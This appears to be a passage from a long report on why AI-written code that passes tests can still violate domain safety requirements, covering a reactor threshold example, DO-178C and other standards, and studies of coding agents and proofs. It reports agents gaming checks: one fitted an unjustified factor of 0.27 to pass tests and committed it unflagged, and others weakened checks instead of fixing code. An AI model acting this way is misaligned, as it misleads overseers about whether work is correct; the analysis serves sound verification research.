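The tests failed throughout, which correctly indicated that something was wrong, but they could not show what it was. Nguyen's description of this problem as one that escaped the tests is therefore only half true.

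The next problem did escape them. Seven outputs now passed, and two were still wrong by 1% to 2%. The agent traced the error to this formula:

**P(k) = P_smooth(k) + e^(−Σ²k²) · (1 + Σ²k²) · P_wave(k)**

Here *k* is the scale, with larger values for shorter distances. P_smooth is the general pattern of clustering, P_wave is the trace of the sound waves, and Σ² is the strength of the blurring. The agent multiplied the correction term (1 + Σ²k²) by a new factor α and tried values between 0 and 1. At α = 0.27, all nine outputs were within 1% of the reference. Every test passed, and the agent committed the change to the project.

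The agent did not report α as a breach of the rule against fudge factors, because it treated α as a free parameter in an existing formula. Nguyen asked whether α corresponded to anything in the theory or had been copied from CLASS-PT, and the agent replied that neither was true. When Nguyen set α to zero, previously correct outputs had errors above 1%, a sign that α was compensating for a fault elsewhere.

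The fault was that this part of the program still used blurring that was equal in all directions. The theory gives

**Σ²(μ) = (1 + f(2 + f)μ²)σ_v² + f²μ²(μ² − 1)σ_BAO²**

where μ is 0 across the line of sight and 1 along it, and *f* describes how fast structures in the universe grow. The two σ² terms measure how far matter has moved. Setting μ to 0 gives σ_v², and setting it to 1 gives (1 + f)² times as much. A single fitted number can't follow that change for every value of *f*, though it may come close enough for one particular universe. The proper correction took three lines and contained no fitted number. The agent had committed the factor only 50 minutes earlier.

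Nguyen writes that the factor would have given wrong predictions for any other cosmology. The project had included tests at other cosmologies from the start, but they did not detect the error. Either the tests did not check the affected outputs closely enough, or the error at those cosmologies was smaller than Nguyen believes.

An agent could choose a reactor's shutdown threshold in the same way. Suppose it has records of past batches and, to reduce needless shutdowns, keeps raising the threshold as long as every recorded batch stays below 130 °C in a simulation. If none of those batches heated faster than 1 °C per second, a threshold of 118 °C would pass. At worst, the contents would be at 121 °C when the sensor read 118 °C, and would gain another 8 °C before the reaction died down, reaching 129 °C. But a batch that heated at the full 2 °C per second would reach 137 °C. Like 0.27, the 118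 °C threshold would fit the test data and have no other justification.

In both cases, asking where the number came from exposes the problem with it. Nguyen's agent answered correctly when asked, but did not raise the question on its own. Nguyen suggests requiring this question whenever an agent introduces a new parameter, which would take little effort.

This was one project with one supervisor, who also wrote the account of it, and the models date from early 2026. The program can't hurt anyone. But the account is unusual because it includes both a number that passed strict tests against an independent reference and the reasons that number was wrong.

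### What a crash-or-hang check can establish

*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) provides the most favourable recent evidence for AI-written programs. In the study, Claude Code, mainly running Opus 4.8, wrote new versions of ten Linux utilities, including `grep`, which searches text, and `make`, which builds programs from source code. The agents worked from the published manuals and were not allowed to read or run the existing versions. Separate agents derived tests from the manual, planned the design, wrote the code and audited it, and a person settled questions the manual left open.

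The researchers then used fuzz testing to compare the new programs with the human-written versions. A fuzz tester feeds a program huge amounts of random or distorted input and records whether it crashes or hangs. They used an older tool, with 4,280 random inputs, and a modern one that looks for inputs that reach new parts of the code. The human-written programs had 19 distinct failures and the AI-written ones had five.

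| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 15 | 2 |
| Hangs | 4 | 3 |

Both crashes in the AI-written programs came from older, human-written libraries that the agents had reused. The human-written programs contained classic mistakes, such as reading past the end of a table, some in code that people have used for decades. This is strong evidence that agents under careful supervision can write robust code, and it contradicts the idea that AI-written programs are generally fragile.

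Crashes and hangs were the weakest source of expected results in the earlier comparison of test oracles, but they let a tester try millions of inputs without working out the right answer for any of them. Any wrong answer therefore passes if it arrives in time. A fuzz tester that sent random temperatures to the shutdown function would find no difference between a threshold of 110 °C and one of 120 °C. It would also miss the fault with NaN readings, which causes no crash.

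A program can crash less because it does less. The human-written version of `tnftp`, a file-transfer tool, crashed on certain unusual characters because of a fault in a library. The AI-written version avoided this crash because it silently discards all characters outside the basic English set. The manual doesn't mention character sets, so the agent didn't violate its specification, but a user whose file names contain accents might still consider this a fault.

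The study also contains some of the clearest evidence that passing tests can mislead. The AI-written `make` passed all the tests that the agents had derived from the manual and went through more than 20 audits, but it could still build little more than a simple C program. The researchers discovered this when they tried to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages with it, and repairing it took about another week. In `less`, a program for reading text files, 11 options were accepted but did nothing. The 1,217 tests that passed, out of 1,221, missed this, and some of them checked only that the option caused no error.

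Shafique and colleagues conclude that the difficulty with large programs now lay in verifying the code rather than writing it. For `make`, the remedy that worked was to use it to build real software, the Linux kernel. This is comparable to taking measurements on the actual reactor, but a failed kernel build carries no risk of harm.

### From general software to safety-relevant software

None of these evaluations measured how often AI-written software causes harm, and their percentages don't apply to software for infusion pumps or reactors. METR's acceptance rates partly reflect style, and the security results depend on the values chosen for two benchmarks. The models and their instructions also keep changing.

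The ways the code failed are more likely to carry over to safety-relevant software, because they don't depend on what the program is for. An agent that can run the acceptance tests for a pump could likewise satisfy them while neglecting the rest of its instructions. Emptying a function to see whether any test fails would work just as well on the pump's software.

Safety engineers have some advantages over Nguyen. A reactor's threshold depends on only a few terms, most of which engineers can measure, and a missing calculation is easier to notice than a wrong idea in cosmology. But Nguyen had a trusted program that gave the right answer for any input, and developers of a new plant or medical device usually have nothing comparable. They also can't gain experience of rare emergencies by experimenting, as the researchers did with `make`.

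The fuzzing results look the easiest to transfer, since a crash is a failure in any program, but someone still has to decide what counts as a hang. For `grep`, the modern fuzz tester waited 10 seconds. If the shutdown program froze for nine seconds when the sensor first read 110 °C, it would pass that check. But the contents could already be at 113 °C and would heat up by another 18 °C during the freeze, so the vessel would exceed its 130 °C limit before the valve began to close. The right time limit, like the threshold, depends on how fast the reactor heats.

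## What safety standards ask for beyond passing tests

A company that writes flight-control software can't get it approved just by showing that it passed its tests. The company also has to show where the tests came from, who checked them and how the requirements relate to the safety of the aircraft. Engineers in regulated industries might therefore say they already know that passing tests isn't enough. If the approval process already catches a badly chosen threshold, the gap between tests and domain requirements mainly affects companies that don't follow that process.

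Aviation is a good case to examine because its software standard, DO-178C, is among the strictest. Two industry bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, completed it in 2011. It is guidance, not law. Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* describes it as an acceptable means of compliance under an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so a company may propose another way to meet the rules.

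### Requirements before tests

DO-178C has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic for the aircraft, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, level D 26 and level E none.

Development starts from system requirements, which engineers write for a whole aircraft system. They allocate some of these to software, and the software developers turn those into high-level requirements, and then into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. Many of these "requirements" are specifications in Zave and Jackson's sense.

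Testers derive their tests from the requirements and include both normal and abnormal inputs. They measure code coverage only after that, and it must reach MC/DC at level A, decision coverage at level B and statement coverage at level C. If the tests leave some code unexecuted, the team has to find out why. The tests may have missed part of a requirement, a requirement may be missing, the code may serve no purpose, or the team may have deliberately disabled it in this version. Writing a test just to run the remaining lines would raise the coverage percentage without identifying the cause.

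*Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) gives an example from drone software. In one file, the tests ran 62% of the statements and 39% of the branches. The unexecuted code included support functions that the modelling tool Simulink had generated, among them one that checks whether a value is NaN. This gap raises the question of what the drone should do if a sensor returns an invalid number.

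Developers must also maintain traceability, which means links in both directions between each system requirement and its code and tests. A reviewer can use these links to look for requirements without tests and code without a requirement. The *DO-178C Compliance Guide* from Modern Requirements, a software vendor, describes broken traceability as the most common starting point for audit findings.

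DO-178C requires independence for the most important checks, meaning that someone other than the developer does them. This applies to 30 of the objectives at level A but only five at level C.

Sometimes developers add a requirement that they can't trace directly to a higher-level one. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement, although the term suggests the opposite. The developers must record why the requirement exists and pass it to the system safety process, where engineers judge whether it could create a hazard.

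### Four places for a wrong threshold

Suppose the reactor's shutdown software had to meet DO-178C at level A, and the system requirements set the shutdown threshold at 110 °C. A manager tells a coding agent to reduce needless shutdowns. The agent changes 110 to 120 in the code and adjusts the tests to match, so every test passes. But each test links to a software requirement that still sets the threshold at 110 °C, and a reviewer who compares the two should reject the tests.

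If the agent also changes the software requirement, the code, the tests and the software requirement will all agree, but another check compares the software requirement with the system requirement. At levels A and B, someone other than the author has to make this comparison.

Suppose the system requirements specify only that the vessel must never exceed 130 °C, and leave the trip threshold to the software developers. If they or their agent choose 120 °C, that is a derived requirement, because no higher-level requirement explains why it is 120 and not 110. The safety engineers should ask for the reason, add the sensor error and the heating after the trip to the 120 °C threshold, and find that the vessel could reach 139 °C.

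| Where the 120 °C is | What should reveal the mistake |
|---|---|
| Code and tests | Comparing the tests with the software requirement |
| Code, tests and software requirement | Comparing the software requirement with the system requirement |
| A software requirement, with no threshold in the system requirements | The safety engineers' assessment of the derived requirement |
| The system requirement itself | Nothing in DO-178C, unless a developer recognises the mistake |

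In the last case, the software can meet every objective because the tests match the requirements, the links are complete and independent reviewers find no discrepancy. DO-178C instructs developers to report inadequate or incorrect inputs to the people who supplied them, but a developer who knows nothing about the reactor has no reason to think 120 °C is incorrect.

The derived-requirement check also has a weakness, because deciding what counts as derived takes judgment. A developer could link "close the valve at 120 °C" to "the vessel must never exceed 130 °C", since the shutdown is meant to enforce that limit. The link would look complete in an audit, and the 120 °C threshold might never go to the safety engineers. A reviewer would still have to confirm that closing the valve at 120 °C keeps the vessel from exceeding 130 °C, which requires knowing how fast the vessel heats.

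### What DO-178C leaves to others

In *Explicate ’78*, NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018) examined this dependence for the FAA by reconstructing the reasoning behind DO-178C as an assurance case. An assurance case is a structured argument that uses evidence to show that a system has some property, such as safety. At level D, the conclusion that the software is acceptably safe depends on the high-level requirements properly reflecting the system requirements and on the finished program satisfying the high-level requirements.

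Both supports are about correctness, and they lead to a conclusion about safety only on the assumption that a separate process has produced system requirements sufficient for safety. Holloway and Graydon consider this assumption reasonable within aviation, where that process exists, but warn that bad system requirements would lead to software that implements them correctly. They also found no objective that directly requires developers to show that the software requirements are complete.

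For many of DO-178C's objectives, Holloway and Graydon could find no explanation of why meeting them was enough to support the intended conclusion. The committee that wrote the standard had tried to produce a comprehensive rationale. Its members mostly agreed that the objectives were needed but not on why. Holloway and Graydon suggest that this may be partly why different assessors demand different things from companies.

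They add that DO-178C alone would not be enough for a field where software developers usually write their own requirements. A team whose coding agent drafts both the requirements and the code would be in much the same position, unless separate safety engineers examine the requirements.

Aviation guidance for those engineers includes ARP4754B, which covers the development of aircraft systems, and ARP4761A, which covers safety assessment. Under ARP4754B, engineers must check that requirements are correct and complete, which is called validation, and justify the assumptions behind them. This step should catch a system requirement of 120 °C, and the people doing it are supposed to know the equipment. It can still fail, as it did when Boeing relied on an assumption about how quickly pilots would react to MCAS. A research report for the FAA, written when DO-178C's predecessor, DO-178B, was in force,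 listed how engineers should specify environmental assumptions and the intent of requirements among its safety issues.

### Cars, industrial plants and medical devices

Standards in other industries divide the work differently. ISO 26262 covers electronic systems in road vehicles, IEC 61508 covers industrial safety systems and serves as a model for several other standards, and IEC 62304 covers medical device software development.

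| Standard | Validation | Where it calls for a recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Leaves validation of system requirements to the system process | Derived requirements, and departures from the approved plans |
| ISO 26262 | Requires safety validation in representative vehicles | Ratings of each hazard, and the use of a method that the standard doesn't list |
| IEC 61508 | Requires validation of the safety system, including its software | The decision to leave out a highly recommended technique |
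| IEC 62304 | Excludes validation of the finished device | The decision to put part of the software in a different safety class from the whole |

ISO 26262 comes closest to requiring direct tests of domain assumptions. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could control it, and they must justify each rating. During validation, they must also check in a vehicle whether drivers can keep control. A carmaker that assumed drivers would react within a second would need evidence beyond software tests for that figure.

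IEC 62304 requires the least validation, but only because other rules cover it. US regulations require medical device makers to validate that a design meets users' needs. Since February 2026, they have done so by incorporating ISO 13485, an international quality standard. A company that met only IEC 62304 could build a pump that matched its specification exactly without ever checking whether nurses could use it safely.

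The standards also differ in how strongly they require reasons. In ISO 26262 and IEC 62304, the reasons in the table are mandatory for anyone claiming to comply. IEC 61508 only says that a team "should" explain why it left out a technique. DO-178C uses "should" throughout, but a company that relies on it for approval has to satisfy its objectives, one of which includes checking the reasons for derived requirements. None of the four requires a recorded reason for every threshold. A reactor company could follow IEC 61508 and document its hazards, safety requirements and choice of methods without recording why the threshold is 110.

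### Qualifying a tool or checking its work

Aviation companies used programs to write code long before language models existed. Under DO-178C, they can either check a tool's output as they would check a person's, or show that the tool is reliable enough to skip some of those checks. The second option is called tool qualification, and a companion document, DO-330, explains how to do it. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) likewise describes qualification as necessary when a company relies on a tool's output without full manual verification.

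A conventional code generator can be qualified. An engineer draws a diagram in a language with exact rules, and the generator translates each element into code in a fixed way. Its makers can therefore write down what every element should produce, trace those rules to the generator's own code and test them. If the generator writes level A software, they have to develop it about as rigorously as if it were flight software itself. The code generator in SCADE, a design tool that manufacturers have used for flight controls, passed this process.

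A language model lacks most of what this process needs. A request in English has no exact meaning, so nobody can list the correct output for every request. Nobody wrote the model's internal numbers to satisfy particular requirements, so a reviewer can't trace them to any. The same request may also produce different code on different days. A developer can prevent this by freezing the model and its settings, but that doesn't make the model safer, because it will still make the same mistakes.

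A team would need 2,995 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than one request in a thousand, according to the formula that Pradas-Gómez and colleagues used at GKN Aerospace. The result would apply only to requests like the ones tested, and the team would have to repeat the tests for the next version of the model.

So the practical choice is to check the output, putting code from a language model through the same reviews, requirements-based tests and coverage analysis as code from a person. Nobody then needs to trust the model. ISO 26262 leads to a similar result. Under that standard, the team assesses whether a fault in the tool could violate a safety requirement and how likely they are to prevent or detect the resulting error. If detection is very likely, the tool needs no qualification.

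This solution depends on who does the checking. If one agent writes the shutdown function, another reviews it, and no engineer repeats the review, the company is relying on the reviewing agent as a verification tool. It must then consider again whether that tool needs to be qualified. The same applies if an agent writes the tests and nobody compares them with the requirements.

### What authorities have said since 2025

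The European Union's aviation safety agency supports this approach in a non-binding discussion paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026. EASA (2026) wrote that AI tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". A company that relies on a tool's output in a safety-related activity without such checks should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper refers to AI tools in general and doesn't mention code.

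EASA's formal proposals deal mainly with AI that operates as part of aviation systems. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers systems that learn from data, and EASA will extend the framework to generative AI later. In June 2026, EASA opened for comment a new version of its AI concept paper that covers more AI techniques and more advanced automation (EASA, 2026). Neither document was binding when published. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate line of work for 2024 to 2027.

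In 2025, the US FAA issued an interim policy on generative AI that covers its own staff and contractors, including those who assess aircraft software, but not the companies that write that software. AIN's *FAA sets interim AI policy agency personnel* (2025) reports that staff may not cite generative AI as direct evidence or authority for a decision. The policy itself, *Generative AI Tools and Services*, makes employees responsible for checking that AI-produced content is valid, accurate and complete before they publish it.

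For cars, the relevant documents come from standards bodies, not regulators. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a workshop on using Linux in safety-related systems, lists ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, and ISO 22440, a draft standard with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The appendix addresses coding agents more directly than ISO/PAS 8800 does, but the draft is not binding. The slides also list ED-324, an aviation standard on AI planned for publication at the end of 2026.

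The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, published draft guidance in January 2025 on devices that contain AI. It covers topics such as training data and how a model performs for different groups of patients. A pump whose ordinary code came from a language model runs no AI, so this guidance has little bearing on it. The pump's maker has the same duties to verify and validate the software as if people had written it.

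Treating AI-written code like any other code is sensible because a wrong threshold is equally dangerous whether a person or an AI wrote it. But this approach assumes that people will check the code as carefully as they did when people wrote it.

### Can a model write the safety argument?

Language models can also produce the documents that authorities read. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, quote a roadmap in which the FAA expects software to generate certification documents automatically. The two NASA researchers looked for scientific evidence that language models could write or criticise assurance arguments.

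They found 14 works on the subject, eight of which evaluated how well the idea worked. Some studies quizzed models about the notation for such arguments, but the answers were in manuals publicly available online. Six tested whether a model could reproduce something people had written. In one, a model looked for weaknesses in 58 statements from an argument about the Large Hadron Collider and fully identified more than half of the weaknesses on a list people had made.

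Graydon and Lehman gave two reasons to put little weight on such results. The examples had appeared in papers published before the models' training ended, so the models may have been repeating what they had seen. The examples were also small academic ones that left out most of what a real aircraft programme has to consider. They concluded that nobody had shown that language models could produce full safety arguments in any field, and that tools for this purpose remained "experimental".

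The studies all date from before May 2025, and current models would probably do better on the same tests. Better scores would not resolve Graydon and Lehman's other objection, which is that automation could tempt people to skip the thinking, in their view the hard part of a safety argument. Somebody who has to explain in writing why 110 °C is safe will probably notice that the shutdown time is missing, but may overlook this when reading a model's fluent explanation. Graydon and Lehman acknowledge that nobody knows how well people supervise this kind of output, and call for experiments to find out.

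Robin Bloomfield, who works on assurance cases at City St George's, University of London, is more hopeful. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (2025), he expects that engineers will have to justify using AI for now, but will one day have to justify not using it. But he also distinguishes people who produce good cases because they struggle from those who do so despite struggling. A tool that removes the struggle would help the second group but could harm the first.

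### Whether the checks will hold

The case for the standards is strong but limited. In the reactor example, DO-178C provides a check for the wrong threshold in three of the four places, and the guidance for system engineers provides one for the fourth. Several of the failures in evaluations of AI-written code would also have faced a check. A reviewer tracing the instructions for Microsoft's table to the code would have had to look for the library, and someone would have had to justify Nguyen's correction factor of 0.27 as a derived requirement. These checks apply whether a person or a model wrote the code.

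AI can also strengthen some of the practices that safety standards ask for. *Who Verifies the Builder?* describes an experiment in which agents wrote tests for three small services containing 46 faults planted by the researchers. Tests from an agent in a fresh session, which had not built the software, detected more of the faults than the builder's own tests. The agent also pointed out ambiguities in the specification, though it occasionally expected a wrong result. Using a model from another company brought no further improvement. An independent agent could therefore take over some of the routine work and leave people more time for the requirements.

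But the same paper relies on human approval to catch errors in the specification, and on evidence from the software in use to reveal false assumptions about the environment. For a reactor or an aircraft, waiting for that evidence could mean waiting for an accident, so more depends on human approval.

The volume of AI-written material matters most at that approval step. A safety engineer who spends ten minutes on each derived requirement can assess about 45 in a working day, while an agent can write that many in a few minutes, each with a plausible reason. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, most developers already thought line-by-line review could not keep up with their agents' code. *Culture Clashes* (2026) notes that language models' growing ability has made them attractive for almost all engineering tasks, even in safety-critical systems. If an agent drafts the requirements and their reasons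 as well as the code, reviewers lose a separate source to check the code against.

Independence also becomes harder to judge. DO-178C defines verification as independent when someone other than the developer does it. If one engineer used a model to write the software and another used the same model to check it, they would satisfy that wording as long as they took responsibility for the results, but both could accept the same error about jet fuel reserves.

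None of this is evidence that AI has already weakened safety reviews in aviation, and the standards give assessors ways to guard against that. Assessors can refuse to approve software if its derived requirements aren't adequately justified, and they can ask the engineer who signed for the 110 °C threshold to explain the calculation. But they see only a sample of the evidence, and even a complete set of links and signatures shows only that somebody approved each requirement. The temperature may never have been recalculated.

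## Methods for bringing domain requirements into the checks

A computer can recalculate the 110 °C threshold whenever the software changes, so nobody has to rely on a signature. But it needs the input figures, and an ordinary test contains only the result. Proof, simulation, written reasons, hazard analysis and monitoring each supply part of the missing information, and they take very different amounts of effort.

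### What a proof covers

A formal proof covers every input the specification allows, whereas a test checks one input at a time. A program called a prover turns the code and its specification into mathematical statements (proof obligations) and tries to prove each one. A proof for the shutdown function would rule out the mutant that closes the valve at exactly 110 °C and leaves it open at 150 °C, even if nobody had thought to test a reading above 110 °C.

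Proof used to be too expensive for most software. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which coding agents, running GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8, wrote security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language that provers can analyse. The agents also wrote nearly all the specifications and proofs. A human supervisor gave general directions and reviewed the results but wrote no code. The software has about 78,000 lines and includes encryption, secure network connections and a messaging program that runs without an ordinary operating system. The prover confirmed all 49,280 proof obligations, and the project also ran 1,600 tests.

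The proofs did not catch two defects. One was in the agent's encoder for FrodoKEM, a key-exchange method that is meant to resist quantum computers and comes in several sizes. The encoder always packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. It passed the published test cases for that size, but the cases for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

The other defect was in SSH, a standard for logging in to remote computers securely. Both computers calculate their encryption keys from the same four values, joined end to end in a fixed order:

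**key = HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session ID)**

K is a shared secret, H is a summary of the exchange so far, and X is a letter that distinguishes the keys. The agent swapped H and X. The opening handshake still succeeded, because it depends only on H. The error appeared when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, an independent and widely used implementation. Testing two copies of the agent's program against each other would not have revealed the error, because both would have made the same mistake.

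For FrodoKEM and SSH, the proofs established only that the programs would never fail through errors such as overflow or reading outside a table. Nobody had formally specified the right output, so Philipp's description of the encoder as a correct proof of a wrong specification overstates the role of the proofs. The project did prove correct results for some simpler components, such as AES encryption. The knowledge missing in the FrodoKEM and SSH failures came from outside the project, through published answers or another team's program. Agents also sometimes weakened a check instead of fixing the code, so somebody had to watch for that.

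A junior developer needed about six weeks for a version of FrodoKEM comparable to the agent's, with the same kind of proof, while the agent's version took about six hours of human supervision. The developer's version therefore took about 40 times as much human time, or 20 times as much if the hours spent on review and on preparing the agent's instructions are included. Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative.

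### Proof as feedback for the agent

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combined code generation with model-driven engineering, in which engineers work with formal models of a system and derive code and analyses from them. In their FORGE pipeline, Claude Opus 4.8 writes a controller in Java from a numbered list of requirements. Software then converts the Java into a state machine, a model of the controller's modes and the conditions for moving between them. Three verification tools check for different kinds of fault, and the pipeline turns each failure into an instruction for the next attempt.

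The researchers tried FORGE on a small ground robot (23 requirements), the safety controller of an underwater vehicle (51), and a robot that searches for chemical leaks (81). None of 30 single attempts passed every check. With feedback, all 15 runs passed after two or three rounds. In another 15 runs, the researchers hid the verification results and showed the model only the errors from compiling and converting the code. All of these runs ended with code that failed at least one verification tool, so the success with feedback depended on the verification results.

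Like a test, a proof can succeed without checking anything about the program. FORGE at first generated some proof obligations that were true of any program, so the verification tools passed them. The researchers replaced these obligations and added a check for others like them.

The underwater vehicle changes mode when an obstacle comes too close. If the requirements set the distance for this change dangerously short, FORGE could still prove that the controller used it correctly. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this limit and list validating the requirements among the steps still needed for certification.

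### Who writes the specification

Specifying even one small module can take a lot of work. In *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code*, Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for two modules used in Scania trucks. One module, which has only 88 lines of code, warns the driver if the steering fluid stays too low. Writing the specifications and verifying the existing code against them took about two person-weeks per module.

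The written requirements for the steering module were poor, and those for both modules relied on unexplained company conventions. The researchers filled the gaps by studying the existing code. This was sensible, but it meant that part of the specification came from the program it was supposed to check. If the code had contained a wrong delay before the warning, the specification could have included the same error.

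In preliminary trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a gearbox module that passed every check. Neither it nor GPT-4o wrote a steering module that the prover could verify within ten minutes, although a timeout doesn't show that the code was wrong.

Models can write formal specifications too. In *AuXSpec* (2026), experts reviewed 100 specifications that two trained models had written and automatic checks had accepted. The experts confirmed 90. The other ten described the right output but defined valid inputs incorrectly. The sample is small, but these errors fit the argument about domain knowledge, because which inputs can occur is a fact about the world. A specification for the shutdown function might assume that the temperature is always a number. The proof would then not cover NaN, and the function would leave the valve open when a faulty sensor returned NaN.

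Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish specifications that provers can read. Such specifications would have turned both of the project's surviving defects into failed proofs, but they would not help with the reactor's threshold, which depends on facts about one plant.

### Putting the reactor into the test

A team can instead add the heating to the test. The program below raises the temperature one degree at a time until the software closes the valve, then adds the heating that occurs after the valve closes.

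```python
def peak_temperature(rate, delay, sensor_error):
    temp = 20
    while not should_close_valve(temp - sensor_error, False, False):
        temp += 1
    return temp + rate * delay

assert peak_temperature(rate=2, delay=8, sensor_error=3) <= 130
```

The last line compares the result with the vessel's limit and contains no threshold, so a wrong threshold in the specification can't affect it. The test passes when the shutdown function uses 110 °C and fails when it uses 120 °C, even though all the unit tests based on the mistaken specification pass at that value.

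This works only if the simulation's own figures are right:

| What the simulation assumes | Peak with a 110 °C threshold | Peak with a 120 °C threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Heating at 2 °C per second for 8 seconds | 129 °C | 139 °C |
| Heating at 0.5 °C per second for 8 seconds | 117 °C | 127 °C |
| No heating after the trip | 113 °C | 123 °C |
| Heating at 2 °C per second for 10 seconds | 133 °C | 143 °C |

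A programmer who left out the heating after the trip, or tried only slow batches, would conclude that 120 °C was safe. The last row describes the plant with the slower valve, and the simulation will not show the danger in that case unless somebody changes the 8 to a 10.

Aircraft simulations partly address this by varying their assumptions. TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend if a collision threatens. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) tested a new version in 500,000 encounters drawn from a model of American air traffic. It simulated several combinations of equipment and pilot response, because assuming that every crew would respond would have repeated the kind of mistake Boeing made with MCAS. When both crews followed their instructions, the risk of a near collision was 1.59% of the risk without TCAS, compared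 with 1.61% for the previous version.

### Whether the cruise control limits were justified

Somebody also has to choose the pass mark for a simulation. In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) had a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, write three versions of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the car in front. Each version had to compile, follow coding rules and pass unit tests. Meeting these requirements took an average of 16.3 rounds of correction. The researchers withheld the details of failed unit tests so that the model could not tailor its code to the tests.

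Each version then controlled a simulated car following another car whose behaviour varied at random. A monitoring program with access to the cars' true positions checked the results. All three versions kept a distance of about 10 metres and never braked harder than 5 m/s². This is a good result for a small model, and it shows that a simulation can check behaviour over time that single-input tests would miss.

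The limits have different origins. An international standard for cruise control, ISO 15622, supplied a rule for the minimum distance:

**minimum distance = max(c, τ · v)**

Here *c* is a fixed distance, τ is a time gap and *v* is the car's speed, so the car must stay further back at higher speeds. The researchers set the other two limits themselves, choosing 10 metres as a balance between safety and comfort. But 10 metres gives the driver one second at 36 km/h and only a third of a second at 108 km/h, so it can't be right at every speed.

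Kirchner and Knoll set the braking limit at 5 m/s² to keep manoeuvres "physically possible". That can't be the whole reason, since an ordinary car can brake much harder on a dry road. The limit was also supposed to apply only outside emergency braking, yet they count it as a success that the cars kept to it even in emergencies. From 72 km/h, a car braking at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop, while one braking at 8 m/s² needs 25. In an emergency, the version that passed this check might therefore hit the car in front when a version that braked harder would not.

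There may be good reasons for a limit of 5 m/s², such as protecting passengers or giving the driver behind time to react. An engineer can't learn these reasons from the simulation, and without them can't tell when the limit should be exceeded.

### Reasons beside the number

Nancy Leveson designed the intent specification to keep the reasons for decisions where engineers will find them. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of *Engineering a Safer World*, describes a format that contains much the same information as an ordinary detailed specification but organizes it by purpose into seven linked levels. The format places reasons and assumptions beside the decisions they support instead of in a separate safety file.

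A threshold in TCAS shows how this could work. After flight trials, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority recommended changing the height difference within which TCAS could alert a crew to another aircraft. The threshold was 1,200 feet, but controllers normally keep aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically. Pilots could therefore get alerts about aircraft that were exactly where they should be. The recommendation was to reduce the threshold to below the standard separation, provided that this had no adverse effects. An intent specification might record the decision like this, below a top level for project plans:

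| Level | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Warn pilots about dangerous traffic without needless alerts. Assumption: controllers keep aircraft 1,000 feet apart |
| 2. Design principles | The threshold must therefore be below 1,000 feet |
| 3. Architecture | The exact conditions for an alert |
| 4 and 5. Design and code | The number itself |
| 6. Operations | Count needless alerts, and review the threshold if the separation rules change |

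An engineer or a coding agent could follow the links up to the reason for the number before changing it. The record also makes the assumption easier to challenge. Some aircraft flying by sight pass only 500 feet above or below others, so a threshold of 900 feet would still cause needless alerts.

A specification can also record the reasons for a system's limits. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, TCAS II is designed for aircraft that approach each other at up to 1,200 knots horizontally and 10,000 feet per minute vertically. Leveson's specification of TCAS derives these figures from the assumption that each aircraft flies at no more than 600 knots and climbs or descends at no more than 5,000 feet per minute. If a faster airliner entered service, a reader of the specification could see which requirement to revisit.

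The format needs only a text editor and hyperlinks. The greater demand is on the experts' time, since they have to write and review the reasons. Leveson expects expert review, rather than automated tools or formal proofs, to find most of the safety-related errors in specifications. This is an experienced engineer's judgment rather than a measured result, but it is consistent with the accidents in which the software met its specification.

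### A credential for 110 °C

An intent specification gives the reasons for a number but doesn't show how far to trust each figure behind it. Shaw proposes recording this in a "credential", a set of entries that each give an attribute, its value, the credibility of that value, and its provenance (where it came from). In her example, a program's response time has one entry for the required time and others for a model's prediction, a benchmark result and an expert's opinion, each with its own credibility.

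For the reactor, with invented credibility ratings and sources, a credential might look like this:

| Attribute | Value | Credibility | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest permitted temperature | 130 °C | high | vessel manufacturer |
| Fastest heating | 2 °C per second | medium | laboratory trials |
| Heating time after the trip | 8 seconds | high | timed on the plant with the present valve |
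| Largest sensor error | 3 °C too low | high | calibration records |
| Margin | 1 °C | medium | engineers' judgment |
| Shutdown threshold | 110 °C | medium | calculated from the entries above |

Shaw intends the provenance to show which values depend on which others, so that a change to one can be carried through to those that depend on it. A short automated test could read the table, calculate the threshold from the reasons for it instead of using a copy of the number, and fail unless the code matches the result, 130 − (2 × 8) − 3 − 1 = 110 °C. It would catch a threshold of 120 °C in the code or the specification. When someone entered 10 seconds for the new valve, the test would fail again until the threshold was 106 °C.

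The credential doesn't help with effects it has no entry for, such as the delay when a sticky ingredient coats the sensor. Shaw proposes credentials but has not measured whether teams keep them up to date.

### Hazard analysis

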